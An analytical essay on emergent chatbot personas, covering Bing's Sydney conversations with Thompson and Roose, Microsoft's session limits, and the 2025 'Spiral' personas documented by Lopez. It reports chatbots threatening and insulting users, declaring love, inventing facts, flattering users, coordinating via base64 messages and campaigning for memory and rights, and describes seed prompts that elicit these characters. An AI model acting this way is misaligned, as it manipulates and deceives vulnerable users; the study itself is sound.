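He started a new session, expressed sympathy for Sydney's situation and asked what an opposite AI would do to Kevin Liu. The chatbot suggested insults, false information and hacking, adding that none of this would be right. Over several more exchanges it named the opposite AI Venom and replayed a chat between itself and Venom, with a smiling emoji after its own lines and a devil after Venom's. It later came up with another opposite, called Fury, and a character called Riley, who had more freedom than Sydney.

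The chatbot tended to become plain Bing again whenever it ran a web search. Thompson suspected that the chatbot gave too much weight to its most recent answer, so a page of search results displaced the character. Such a persona relies heavily on the user, and Thompson compared the experience to a video game in which the player has to unlock Sydney again after each setback.

The ending is harder to attribute to Thompson. He called Sydney a girl, it objected, and he refused to apologize. It then said that he wasn't a good person and that it would block him from using Bing. In the *Avatar* quarrel, too, the chatbot had ended up judging the user's character over a small disagreement.

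### Kevin Roose's conversation, message by message

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots of people testing what the chatbot would say. On the evening of Valentine's Day, he spent two hours doing the same. The transcript appeared with Roose's *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). It includes his 61 messages and all of the chatbot's replies except three that a safety filter deleted, which he summarized.

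The chatbot introduced itself as Bing and refused to give its codename. Roose was the first to use the name Sydney, asking in his third message if that was who it was. When he asked about its rules, it said it felt good about them and didn't wish to change any. He asked what new ability it would like, and it chose seeing images. He then asked about anxiety and stress, and suggested that people who made hateful requests might only be testing it. Roose had been kind but hadn't yet mentioned friendship when the chatbot, in its 14th reply, told him how he could make it "your friend and partner and ally", followed by an emoji with hearts for eyes.

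In his 15th message, Roose asked the chatbot what its shadow self was like, using Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. The chatbot summarized Jung from a web search and avoided the question, saying "I'm just a chat mode." In the next paragraph, it wrote that maybe it did have a shadow self, and that maybe this was the part that wished it could change its rules. Roose had been the first to suggest that wish, and the chatbot had denied having it eight messages earlier.

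Roose repeated the wish in message 16 and asked the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible". It warned him that what followed was "not the real me" and "just an experiment", then played the part he had asked for. Newspapers quoted its lines about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive. Roose praised its honesty and told it to "keep doing that".

He then asked which destructive acts would satisfy the shadow self. The filter deleted the answer, and the chatbot twice refused to repeat it. When he rephrased the question as a hypothetical, it listed hacking, creating fake accounts and deleting Bing's data. He asked for something more extreme, and the filter deleted that answer too. The chatbot then asked to change the subject. When he urged it, "as a friend", to continue, it called him "pushy or manipulative" and soon told him to go away.

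After a single apology from Roose, the chatbot became friendly again in one message. It forgave him, asked for forgiveness in return and agreed to be friends. This is a counterexample to Nardo's observation, made in arguing for the Waluigi effect, that Bing's chatbot never became friendly again after turning rude.

Roose then asked the chatbot about the people who had built it, and it invented Alice, Bob and Carol. When he asked for surnames and funny stories, it supplied those too, including a story about a birthday cake made with salt. He said he couldn't find the names on the companies' websites. It replied that its creators had given it false names to hide their identities from it. Roose called this unfair, and in its next reply the chatbot said its creators were lying to it and hurting it. This grievance resulted from the chatbot's invented names, Roose's challenge to them and his sympathetic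 comment.

After another exchange about hacking, the chatbot ended its 41st reply by asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it. He wrote, "i trust you and i like you!" The chatbot said that he made it feel alive, then offered him a question, a secret or a hug. He asked for a secret, "something you've never told anyone". It spent a whole reply building suspense. When he told it to go on, in message 44, it said it wasn't Bing and wrote, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you."

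Roose wrote that the chatbot's declaration of love came out of nowhere. He hadn't asked for love or mentioned it, but he had asked for a secret and had just said that he liked the chatbot. In a story, a confession of love would be a natural next step. The chatbot had prompted both of Roose's remarks, however, by asking if he liked it and by offering to tell him a secret. Both steered this part of the conversation, with the chatbot suggesting each step and Roose accepting it.

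At that point he stopped accepting what Sydney said. He asked why Sydney was in love with him, said he didn't believe it, called the situation weird and accused Sydney of manipulation. From message 50 he repeatedly tried to change the subject.

| Roose's message | What he wrote | The chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Asked if it was ready for its new responsibilities in search | It hated them and loved only talking to him |
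| 52 | Asked to change the topic because he was uncomfortable | It agreed, then proposed talking about "us" and love |
| 56 | Suggested movies | It wanted to watch romantic ones with him |
| 57 | Asked for its favorite science fiction movie | It disliked them because they weren't about the two of them |
| 58 | Asked which programming languages it knew | Python, C++ and Java, but not "the language of love" |
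| 59 | Asked for help buying a rake | Ordinary shopping advice, with no mention of love |
| 61 | Said he had the feeling it wanted to talk about something else | It wanted "to love you and be loved by you" |

The questions about science fiction and programming are the best evidence in the transcript against simple steering, since neither was romantic. But by then the context held more than a dozen replies from a lovesick character, and even an ideal predictor would predict more of the same character. The 13 replies from the 46th to the 58th all ended with the same three questions about believing, trusting and liking. Once a chatbot has written the same ending several times, the most probable next ending is that one. The rake was the only new subject that stopped the pattern, and it triggered a web search. A web search had also brought Thompson's chatbot back to Bing.

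*Role-Play with Large Language Models* attributes the declarations of love to the familiarity of love triangles in fiction. A chatbot trained on thousands of these stories can easily play the rejected lover. This fits the later replies, in which Sydney insisted that Roose didn't love his wife. But there was no triangle yet when Sydney first declared its love, because Roose didn't mention his marriage until nine messages later, in message 53.

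### Microsoft's explanation and the five-turn limit

According to GeekWire, Microsoft published its explanation on the night of Wednesday, February 15, hours before Roose's column appeared. Microsoft blamed the chatbot's mirroring of the user's tone and also long sessions, which it said could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It added that the unwanted style required "a lot of prompting", so most people would never see it. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love.

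The mirroring explains the shadow self well but the love badly, because Roose's tone went from friendly to uneasy while the chatbot's became more passionate. The chatbot did copy his phrasing. When he accused it of "love-bombing", it answered that it preferred to "love-learn" him. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024), a linguistic analysis of the transcript, describes how it repeated Roose's words while giving them meanings he hadn't intended. Confusion about the question seems unlikely, since each reply answered his latest message. His 15th message was about the shadow self, so we can't use the transcript to separate the effect of that subject from the effect of reaching Microsoft's threshold of 15 questions.

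Microsoft first considered adding finer control over the chatbot's tone and a button to clear the context. It soon limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply, and the context was cleared after every session. Microsoft said that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Under this limit, Roose would have had to stop after asking to see the rules, ten messages before the shadow self came up. Von Hagen would still have received his threat, and the Reddit user with the missing conversation would just have reached "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" So the limit only addressed problems that arose in long conversations. It restricted how far a user could steer the chatbot, and it also kept the chatbot's own odd replies from accumulating.

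The blog post *I am Sydney*, dated February 18, 2023, describes the revised chatbot as far harder to manipulate. The limit on conversation length may have caused this, but Microsoft was also releasing other updates daily. The post expresses regret that the earlier conversations weren't saved and paraphrases them from memory. Nobody can repeat them now because the model versions that produced them are no longer available.

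### Search results and the tests in India

Sydney played different roles with different users, from Roose's lover to von Hagen's guardian of the rules. But people who wrote very different things got the same strings of short parallel sentences, the same emoji and the same injured pride. Improvisation with the user can't fully explain these similarities, so some of them must have come from what the conversations had in common.

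The conversations had hidden instructions in common. The phrase "confidential and permanent" appeared in several of the quarrels, and a character with secret rules has a reason to treat anyone who leaks them as a threat. These instructions are part of the context, so the model could react this way without any special tendency from training. But the leaked text contains no instruction to insult users about a film or fall in love with them.

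Web search was another common source. Gwern pointed out that when a user asked about Sydney, the chatbot could look itself up and find accounts of its own worst conversations. These accounts became part of the context and made similar replies more likely, and users would post those replies online, where later searches could find them. When a reporter for Tom's Hardware asked about the bad publicity and the people who had "hacked" it, the chatbot said that two people in particular had harmed it and that it would like to sue several publications.

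This loop can explain conversations about Bing itself after the first stories had spread. It doesn't explain the quarrel over a film, and in Thompson's case searching made Sydney disappear. The strongest evidence that Sydney could appear without press coverage comes from India, where Microsoft had been testing a chatbot before the launch.

On November 23, 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot. Fortune (2023) quotes the chatbot telling Gupta, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) quotes a longer passage that includes "I am perfect and superior. I am enlightened and transcendent." Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

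No journalist had written about Sydney by then, so the chatbot can't have learned to be hostile from news coverage of itself. Gupta may still have steered it toward hostility. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta became more aggressive as the exchange went on, swearing at the chatbot and threatening it.

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, had said that a year of tests brought "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Microsoft told Matsakis that its tests in India had begun in late 2020 with earlier models, but it is not known which model Gupta was using. If it was the one released in February, the thread is an early example of the same problem. If it was an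 older one, two different models had behaved in a similar way, and Microsoft's instructions or training data would be the most likely causes.

### What training may have contributed

The name is the easiest part of Sydney to explain. Microsoft had used it for years, and it appeared throughout the leaked rules, so the chatbot could read it there. According to Gwern, Microsoft executives blamed the codename on something left over from training, in which case the model might have used the name even without instructions. Neither explanation accounts for much of the chatbot's behavior.

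Gwern's main hypothesis is that Sydney had its temperament because Microsoft, rushing to release its chatbot before Google could, skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT, people rate a model's replies and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. Gwern proposed that Microsoft had only fine-tuned an early version of GPT-4, training it further to imitate sample dialogues.

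A model trained this way learns to write like an assistant when a conversation resembles the samples. It isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes, because the samples don't contain them. After one strange reply, the conversation looks less like the samples and more like an argument on an internet forum, so a second strange reply becomes more likely. Gwern contrasted this with ChatGPT, which usually returned to normal after an odd turn. Sydney's constant repetition also fits this explanation, since base models often get stuck in loops, which human raters would penalize.

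This is weak anchoring, but Gwern also suggested a possible source for the particular character. Microsoft had old collections of chatbot dialogues, and if it used them for fine-tuning, a conversation that came to resemble them would bring out their emoji and emotional manipulation. That would draw the model toward one specific character, which would explain why Sydney sounded so similar across users.

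Gwern later called the hypothesis confirmed, which is too strong. Microsoft did confirm that the model was an early GPT-4. The evidence that it had skipped RLHF is indirect:

- A detailed Microsoft presentation on making the model safe described filters and labeled examples without mentioning RLHF.
- A Microsoft manager wrote on March 1 about "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" in a way that Gwern took to mean that RLHF was a recent addition.
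- The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training.

All three fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit a model that had received some RLHF and needed more. On February 15, Willison had independently guessed from the existence of the leaked rules that Microsoft relied on written instructions instead of RLHF. But a company can also give written rules to a model trained with RLHF, so his guess adds little evidence.

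Another possibility, which worried Hubinger, was that hostile behavior is harder to train out of more powerful models. Bing's model was more powerful than ChatGPT's, so in that case Microsoft could have used the same methods as OpenAI and still ended up with Sydney. One commenter proposed instead that Microsoft had deliberately trained the chatbot to be firm with people who attempted prompt injection, and that the firmness had spread to harmless conversations. This would explain the threat to von Hagen better than the declarations to Roose. Gwern replied that outsiders did not know how Microsoft had trained it. The companies have never fully disclosed this, so none of these accounts has been confirmed or ruled out.

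### Sydney in later models

Sydney soon became part of the text on which companies train new models. Gwern predicted this in February 2023, arguing that every article and screenshot would make the character easier to bring out in future models. A year and a half later, *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* reported that people had met similar personas in Claude 3 Opus, Microsoft Copilot and the base model of Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama samples were the most striking, which makes sense for a large model with no post-training to hide the character. Gwern gives no transcripts, so readers can't judge the resemblance or see what the users had typed.

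Milička and Bednářová (2026) made a more systematic collection in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*. They had 12 models write fables about pairs of animals, many of them as hidden metaphors for relations between humans and AI. Each model wrote 126 fables with no hidden instructions, 126 with the leaked Bing rules and 126 with only the words "You are Sydney". Two of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, came from families that might have run the original Sydney. Milička and Bednářová say that even these can't reproduce it, because the available versions are different.

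Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with "You are Sydney", wrote a fable in which a turtle and a hedgehog confess their weaknesses in matching strings of short sentences: "I'm overwhelmed. I'm scattered. I'm insecure." Milička and Bednářová recognize this as Sydney's style. They think Sydney's repetition in 2023 probably came from badly chosen settings in the software that picks each token. Their own settings didn't have this problem, so Claude would have to have learned the style from text by or about Sydney. But they offer the passage only as an example and haven't yet measured how often the style occurs with and without the name.

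A three-word prompt naming the already famous Sydney apparently did more to produce the character than the old Bing rules describing how Sydney should behave. Claude 3 Opus played Sydney freely when told only that it was Sydney, but refused to write 59 of the 126 fables under the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the rules by stating that it was Claude, but still wrote the fable.

Each of these fables was a single reply from a model that had been given the name Sydney, which amounts to asking it to play a pirate. The fables suggest that a model can learn an improbable persona from reports about that persona. They don't show whether such reports also make the persona more likely to appear when nobody names it, which experiments with training data can test more directly.

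## Field reports of a shared mystical character since 2025

Sydney appeared in one company's product, and its conversations shared a codename and a set of hidden instructions. The mystical characters of 2025, by contrast, appeared under many names in the private chats of people who had mostly never met, yet they used much the same words and symbols. Users who steer their chatbots independently should end up with different characters. The resemblance is therefore the main reason to suspect that something pulls chatbots toward this particular character, provided the resemblance is real and the users were independent.

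### How Lopez collected the cases

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. She read them without using AI, in case a chatbot tampered with the results. She soon decided that psychosis was the wrong category. Most of the people she found had not lost touch with reality, but they were posting on behalf of chatbots that claimed to be awake and wrote about spirals.

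Lopez recorded 115 cases and saw many more that she didn't get around to recording. Roughly 30 percent of the accounts were new. The others had often been dormant or belonged to people who used to post about something else.

These posts show the character a user ended up with, but rarely the messages that led to it. When a commenter asked how much prompting the characters had required, Lopez replied that most cases didn't contain enough information to tell. Several times, users had described the change as taking a few days.

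She estimated 2,000 to 10,000 cases in total but said she was not at all confident in that range. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives only the upper figure, about 10,000 at one point in 2025, and calls it uncertain. One commenter objected that most people write little or nothing online. If the affected users are the same, there could be more than a million of them. But if the chatbots persuade them to post, Reddit would show a much larger share of the cases, and a few thousand would be about right. Nobody has tested either assumption.

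Lopez put the number of ChatGPT users at around 800 million, so 10,000 cases would be one user in 80,000. In the worked example, an ideal predictor produced an unprompted mystic in up to one long conversation in 5,000. That example used an invented prior, and most users don't have long conversations, but the comparison shows that the number of cases proves little. An ideal predictor could produce this many strange characters, though it would be less likely to produce the same one each time.

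### From awakening to project

A typical case began in April 2025, when a user announced that ChatGPT had "awakened" or that some being had emerged from it. Almost all the cases came from ChatGPT, probably from GPT-4o. Lopez mentions a rare exception, a man who seemed to have used only DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot.

The user then introduced the character on several forums about AI consciousness, usually with a short preamble followed by the chatbot's long statement about its own existence. After that, the user gradually posted less about earlier interests, and the chatbot wrote most of the account's posts. The user and the chatbot called themselves a dyad and signed their posts together, often with a title and a row of symbols. Many of these relationships became romantic.

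Some pairs went on to start a project. In 2025 Lopez called this "a very consistent development", but when she restated her findings for CivAI in March 2026, she put the share at about 30 percent. If that refers to the 115 recorded cases, it is about 35 people. These pairs founded forums, published manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. Memory between chats was one of their main demands. Many also wrote texts meant to evoke such characters in other people's chatbots.

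In the last stage the chatbots wrote to each other through their users, who copied the messages back and forth. Two of the chatbots switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Lopez decoded their messages and found rules against violence, along with a plan for posting on social media and recruiting people to test prompts. She presumed that the users no longer knew what they were passing on. But anyone who recognizes base64 can decode it, and a commenter wondered why chatbots that can write code hadn't built an encrypted channel. Base64 fits a story about conspiring machines better than a real attempt at secrecy.

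Lopez arranged these stages by month partly to make them easier to follow, and warned that their timing and order varied. Some users left early, often because the chatbot had told too blatant a lie. One user had believed in a character for six months when a newer Claude model questioned its claims. When confronted with this, the ChatGPT character said it had only been trying to please. A general tendency to agree with users would explain both why the chatbot kept up the character for so long and why it gave it up so quickly. Lopez thinks the confession was probably another attempt to please, so it is weak evidence about why the character had appeared.

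### The shared vocabulary

These terms recur in the posts that Lopez collected:

| Term | Meaning in the posts |
|---|---|
| The Spiral | Unity, self-awareness and growth of AIs |
| Recursion | Roughly the same; in programming, a procedure that calls itself |
| The Flame | The chatbot's own form of self-awareness |
| Flamebearer | The human partner |
| The Ache | The pain of having no memory from one chat to the next |
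| Seed | A short prompt that evokes a character of this kind |
| Spore | A record of one particular character, used to bring it back |

The chatbots also decorated their messages with emoji and alchemical symbols, especially triangles. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* also lists the words "resonance", "lattice", "harmonics" and "fractals".

Some messages consisted almost entirely of symbols, supposedly for other AIs to read. Lopez gave one to several models, telling them only that it was intended for an AI. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 all interpreted it as a message about freeing the mind from confinement. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, interpreted it as practical advice about protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 said it had no meaning. Lopez concluded that the symbols conveyed a little meaning, mostly because the emoji depicted the ideas. A broken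 chain, for example, suggests freedom to any reader. Chatbots can therefore appear to understand each other without sharing a secret language.

A few characters were hostile to the Spiral, and others claimed complete sovereignty. Lopez thinks these characters reflected their users' views. Users could evidently steer a character's opinion of the Spiral, even if they hadn't brought it up.

### Did the search create the resemblance?

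Lopez recommends the alchemical triangles as a good way to recognize these characters. If she used them to find cases, we should expect those cases to contain triangles. To measure a pull toward this type of character, we would need to know its share of all the strange characters of 2025, and nobody has counted the others.

Suppose 100,000 chatbots took on strange characters that year, in 100 varieties of 1,000 each. A researcher who found the forums of one variety could collect hundreds of nearly identical cases, even though the models were no more likely to produce that variety than any other. Forums make this more likely because people with similar chatbots have a reason to gather in the same place.

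But Lopez wasn't looking for spirals when she started, and reporters had come across similar language before she published. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes a Rolling Stone article from that May about a man who first used ChatGPT to organize his schedule. His partner said that within weeks it was calling him a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker". In OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), a woman named Small, who used ChatGPT to outline screenplays, says she was doing her regular writing in spring 2025 when it told her it had been with her "through lifetimes". It later told her that she was 42,000 years old, and their conversations came to include "spiral time". Tanner's Lumina, which called him a "spark bearer", also seems to resemble the characters that call their users Flamebearers.

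Reporters choose striking stories too, and past lives and starchildren are standard New Age themes, so their cases are better evidence that GPT-4o drifted toward mysticism than toward the detailed character in Lopez's survey. Small's account is the hardest to explain by steering, because she remembers working on something else. But she was recalling a conversation from many months earlier, and she had been writing fiction with the chatbot, which may have made a dramatic speech more likely.

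### Copying between users

A shared prompt can be enough to produce a shared character. In the few transcripts Lopez had found by September 2025, the user had often begun with a seed prompt from the internet. She tried some seed prompts on GPT-5, and about half produced that sort of character, as far as she could judge.

In the version for CivAI, however, Lopez wrote that the characters usually seemed to appear spontaneously. The two statements rest on different evidence. The transcripts show what users typed, but the people who publish them may also be the ones most interested in sharing prompts. The impression of spontaneity comes largely from users' accounts, which may leave out a prompt or leading question they have forgotten. Lopez later commented that she had no transcript of a spontaneous awakening.

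Users could also meet the character in a chatbot that someone else had already steered toward it. The psychiatrist Tom Pollak, in *Spiralware*, describes a version of ChatGPT called The Architect, which the entrepreneur and mystic Robert Edward Grant announced to some 700,000 Instagram followers in early 2025. Grant had customized it with his writings on sacred geometry and ancient civilizations, and it told people about their past lives. Pollak also found scripts on Reddit for awakening a chatbot, and a spellbook, previously on sale on Etsy, for bonding with one.

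One commenter on Lopez's survey had spent about three months under the influence of such a character. This user had heard of other people's personas and wanted to study them, so the case was not independent of the rest. The user passed transcripts between several models, then had the character condense itself into a short text. The text brought the character back in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, returned to normal. Steering can explain how the character moved from one company's chatbot to another's, because the text carried it. The differences between the models show that some were better anchored than others.

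Lopez had reasons to doubt that copying explained everything. Many of the forums had about ten subscribers and one active member, who wrote only about their own chatbot. Some users were upset to find their discoveries in other people's posts and thought somebody had stolen them, which suggests that they hadn't knowingly copied anything. But a person can pick up a word without remembering where, and a user who asks a chatbot about the Spiral after seeing one post about it has already given it a lot of evidence for the character.

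Copying through training data is a less likely explanation for how the wave began. Commenters pointed out that the models in use in April 2025 were trained on text collected before the posts appeared. Any copying would therefore have had to happen through prompts at first. A chatbot must also have used the words before anyone could copy them, but one unusual conversation would have been enough, and that could happen even if models had no general tendency toward this character.

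A commenter asked how much of the character came from the seed, and suggested that if very little did, the closest comparison would be a prion, a misfolded protein that causes others to misfold. A prion transmits hardly any information because the other proteins could already take that shape. Likewise, a seed might only trigger a character the model could already produce. Researchers could test this by giving one model many differently worded seeds and checking whether they all led to the same character.

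Lopez came close to the prion view when discussing a case in which the seed had only 24 words. She concluded that the behavior must already have been inside the AI. The shortness of the prompt doesn't prove this, because even the three words "You are Sydney" can produce a detailed character. Such a response shows that the model can construct the character, but not that it would move toward it without the prompt.

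The rest of that conversation, which runs to about 100,000 words, may be more revealing. The character appeared immediately after the seed and soon got the user to spread seeds of his own, but other parts of the shared vocabulary accumulated gradually. If the chatbot introduced these terms and the user had never seen them, they are evidence of a pull toward the character. Lopez cautions that the user may have had stored memories, special instructions and earlier chats that the transcript doesn't contain.

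### Similar users with similar questions

According to Lopez, the best predictors of who would be affected were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. To her surprise, using chatbots for romantic role-play didn't seem to matter. She had no comparison group of unaffected users, so these are impressions. But if they are right, many affected users had similar backgrounds and probably wrote similar messages.

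This explains the mysticism better than it explains the details. An interest in crystals doesn't obviously lead to alchemical triangles or to recursion, a term from programming and mathematics. Lopez also found successful developers, AI enthusiasts and people who had once sneered at AI enthusiasts.

These people did have one subject in common, because they were all talking to an AI and at some point discussed what it was. Lopez herself largely accepts an explanation based on this. When a user starts treating a chatbot as conscious, both draw on stories about conscious machines, and the chatbot plays the machine. The machines in these stories typically complain of captivity, want rights and look for others of their kind. The user doesn't have to ask for any of these traits, because they all follow from the assumption that the chatbot is conscious.

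The Ache may have the same origin. Lopez finds it striking because humans don't experience being reset after every conversation, and she knows of no science fiction trope about it. In the version for CivAI, she suggests that the model is predicting what a human in this position might feel, which is speaker inference. A commenter pointed to a precedent in Bo Burnham's comedy special *Inside*, where a sock puppet describes what existing is like when it isn't on anyone's hand.

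It is harder to explain why so many chatbots used the word "ache" for this feeling. The same commenter had been asking most of the major models since ChatGPT 3.5 to write the best sentence they could. The results were repeatedly about abandoned lighthouses and mapmakers who find reality too hard to map. A model can evidently favor certain images without favoring a certain character. Chatbots in a similar situation could therefore arrive at the same theme and, because they share habits of style, describe it in the same words. To an observer, this would look like one character appearing to many users. These habits are learned, but they are much weaker tendencies than a pull toward a complete personality.

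### Common source texts

Language models learn from many of the same books and websites, so several of them could have learned the character from the same sources. According to Gizmodo, the chatbots were probably copying cultish language from their training data. Lopez's readers proposed more specific sources, including the video game *Alan Wake 2*, whose marketing contrasted loops with spirals, and the Japanese horror comic *Uzumaki*, about a town obsessed with spirals. Others suggested the anime series *Gurren Lagann*, in which spiral energy drives evolution, and the SCP Foundation, a large online collection of horror fiction. Pollak points further back, to the triple spirals carved at Newgrange in Ireland before the Egyptian pyramids were built and to Carl Jung's idea that psychological growth moves in spirals.

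Finding a text that mentions spirals proves almost nothing, because there are so many candidates. Lopez gives the example of a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has said that he regrets the paperclips, and he occasionally speaks of tiny spirals instead. If he had used spirals from the beginning, people would now say that the chatbots of 2025 were acting out his story. They would be wrong, because the actual story was about paperclips and the chatbots still talked about spirals.

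Writing by earlier models is more useful evidence. John David Pressman, who had been experimenting with base models since at least 2022, replied to Lopez that when the models wrote about themselves, they repeatedly turned to the same themes, including recursion, dreams, the void, weaving and stories that break off to address the reader. One of his examples, from Meta's Llama 2 70B, dates from September 2023. He had never seen "the Ache" in their writing. This suggests that parts of the character existed in several companies' models long before the wave, while at least one of its common words was newer. But Pressman and his friends had been looking for such passages, and he gave no count of how often they appeared.

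Another commenter informally tested models with output from a program that generates New Age nonsense. Qwen3 and o3 replied with more mysticism. The commenter then shuffled words from two esoteric books, *The Kybalion* and *The Law of One*, into mostly incoherent text, and none of the models tried became mystical. Pasting a model's analysis of one of these passages into a new chat brought the mysticism back. A mystical speaker is presumably easier to infer from coherent prose than from a jumble of mystical words. The commenter didn't try prompts in an unrelated style, so the experiment can't show that mysticism is easier to evoke than other styles, such as pirate talk.

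Source texts are a possible cause of a specific pull, not really an alternative to it. They can influence a model only by changing its weights during training, and a pull must come from something in training. If a model was trained on so much text about spirals that it mentions them with little prompting, that text explains where the pull came from.

### Reproducing the character in Gemma

Most of these explanations concern conversations that nobody can repeat. TechRepublic reports that Lopez also produced the behavior herself with Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google DeepMind. Its training data ends in August 2024, months before the first cases that match her pattern.

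Gemma therefore can't have learned the character from the 2025 posts about spiral personas, although imitating such posts would be the most natural explanation for any model released after the wave. Gemma also comes from a different company than ChatGPT, so OpenAI's particular training isn't necessary for the behavior.

The result is stronger evidence of a pull toward the mystical character if it took little prompting. TechRepublic describes the behavior only as "Spiralism-like" and doesn't give the messages or the number of attempts. If Lopez used a seed prompt, the prompt may have supplied the character, and the result would show only that Gemma can follow a suggestion. The case for a pull would be strong if a few neutral questions about Gemma's identity were enough to produce the behavior. TechRepublic also doesn't mention any attempt to evoke an equally improbable character, such as a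 pirate, for comparison.

Lopez's descriptions of other models are also imprecise about how much prompting the character needed. She told CivAI's readers that GPT-4o needed neither a seed nor "all that much goading" to start preaching about the Spiral, which implies that it needed some. In her original survey, she thought that almost any model would produce the character if a user tried to get it, but that GPT-4o was practically the only one to do so "out of nowhere". She suspected that Claude's "spiritual bliss" conversations were another instance of the phenomenon.

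If she is right about the difference, many models can construct this character, but GPT-4o did so unusually readily. The cause could be a stronger pull toward this character in particular, or it could be GPT-4o's weak anchoring or general agreeableness acting on material that all the models share.

### What was spreading?

Lopez called the relationship between character and user parasitic when it harmed the user, without assuming that the character had a plan. She considered three possibilities, which could all be partly true. The characters might be friends with fairly human wishes. They might be accidental parasites, which spread because the ones that get users to post about them become more common. Or they might be agents that pursue their own goals, possibly including a takeover. She thought accidental parasitism without malice was the most likely.

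Harm is hard to judge from Reddit posts. When a commenter challenged Lopez's claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, she agreed that she had probably overstated it and revised the text.

Lopez argued that if the characters are agents, they are among the clearest signs of what AIs want, because people with very different interests ended up posting about the same things. This argument holds only if the users were independent of one another. Her explanation based on science fiction gives the same apparent goals a less dramatic origin. She replied that the origin may not matter much in practice, because a chatbot that plays a manipulative character with a real person is manipulating that person, whatever made it take the role.

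The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist thought Lopez had left out the people, and compared the account to describing Christianity as a strange kind of text that makes its hosts put up large buildings and repeat the word "Christ", without mentioning what Christians believe. Users who think a conscious being is in distress have an ordinary reason to publish its messages. Another commenter found Lopez's approach refreshing, because an idea can spread whether or not it is true. nostalgebraist answered that nobody can predict which ideas will spread without knowing why people choose to pass them on.

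Lopez said she had been reluctant to psychoanalyze strangers, but her impression was that many users felt hopeful and important, and that much of the feeling of importance came from the chatbot. Others replied that the chatbot had more likely strengthened a feeling users already had. The disagreement matters for steering, because if the chatbot made users feel important, it also partly caused the messages that feeling led them to write.

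Raymond Douglas took the biology more literally. In *Persona Parasitology*, he argues that the parasite is a pattern of information that can live in both people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A kind and sincere character could then be a symptom of a pattern that spreads at its users' expense, so the character's good intentions would not guarantee safety. A character's apparent wish to spread also might not be what makes the pattern spread.

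Douglas used this to predict that characters that depend on a long private relationship should become milder, because they need a user who can function, while those that spread through public posts can do more damage and still spread. Features that help with copying, such as seeds and campaigns for AI rights, should last longer than decoration such as spirals and triangles. He expected distinct strains within about a year, and wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection. He conceded that a small population might not have gone through enough rounds of copying by then.

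A commenter objected that new cases had largely stopped appearing at scale once OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and inferred that the behavior came from that model's training, not from a transferable character. TechRepublic, citing The Verge, also reports a sharp drop in posts after the retirement. However, about half of the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still devoted to the subject. Prompts and committed users can apparently keep existing characters going without the model that started most of them.

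Pollak agrees with Lopez that psychosis was the exception. He sees the delusional cases as the extreme end of a much broader range of experiences, many of them harmless or even valuable. He thinks they share their mechanisms with ordinary chatbot use, including fluent language, constant affirmation and a memory that feels like friendship. He also suspects that long, rambling replies play a part, because they give each reader more chances to find something personal. A user who answers only those passages would also steer the chatbot toward more of them. Pollak bases his account on product pages, clinical anecdotes and press reports, and his own study of how people use AI for spiritual purposes was still at the analysis stage when he wrote it.

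## Chat logs of users drawn into delusions

A full chat log contains both sides of the conversation in order, unlike most of the Reddit posts that Lopez collected. If a chatbot speaks as a prophet, a reader can check whether the user had asked it to, which is impossible with a screenshot of only the chatbot's most striking replies.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

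### Nineteen users and 28 codes

Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The harm was often severe, and one participant died by suicide.

The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how often long conversations go wrong.

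Of the 11 participants whose model the researchers could identify, ten had mostly used GPT-4o and one mostly GPT-5. One participant supplied 31 percent of all the messages. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

The team read the logs and drew up 53 codes, which they later cut to 28. Each code is a label for one kind of behavior, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fit each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A code counted as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

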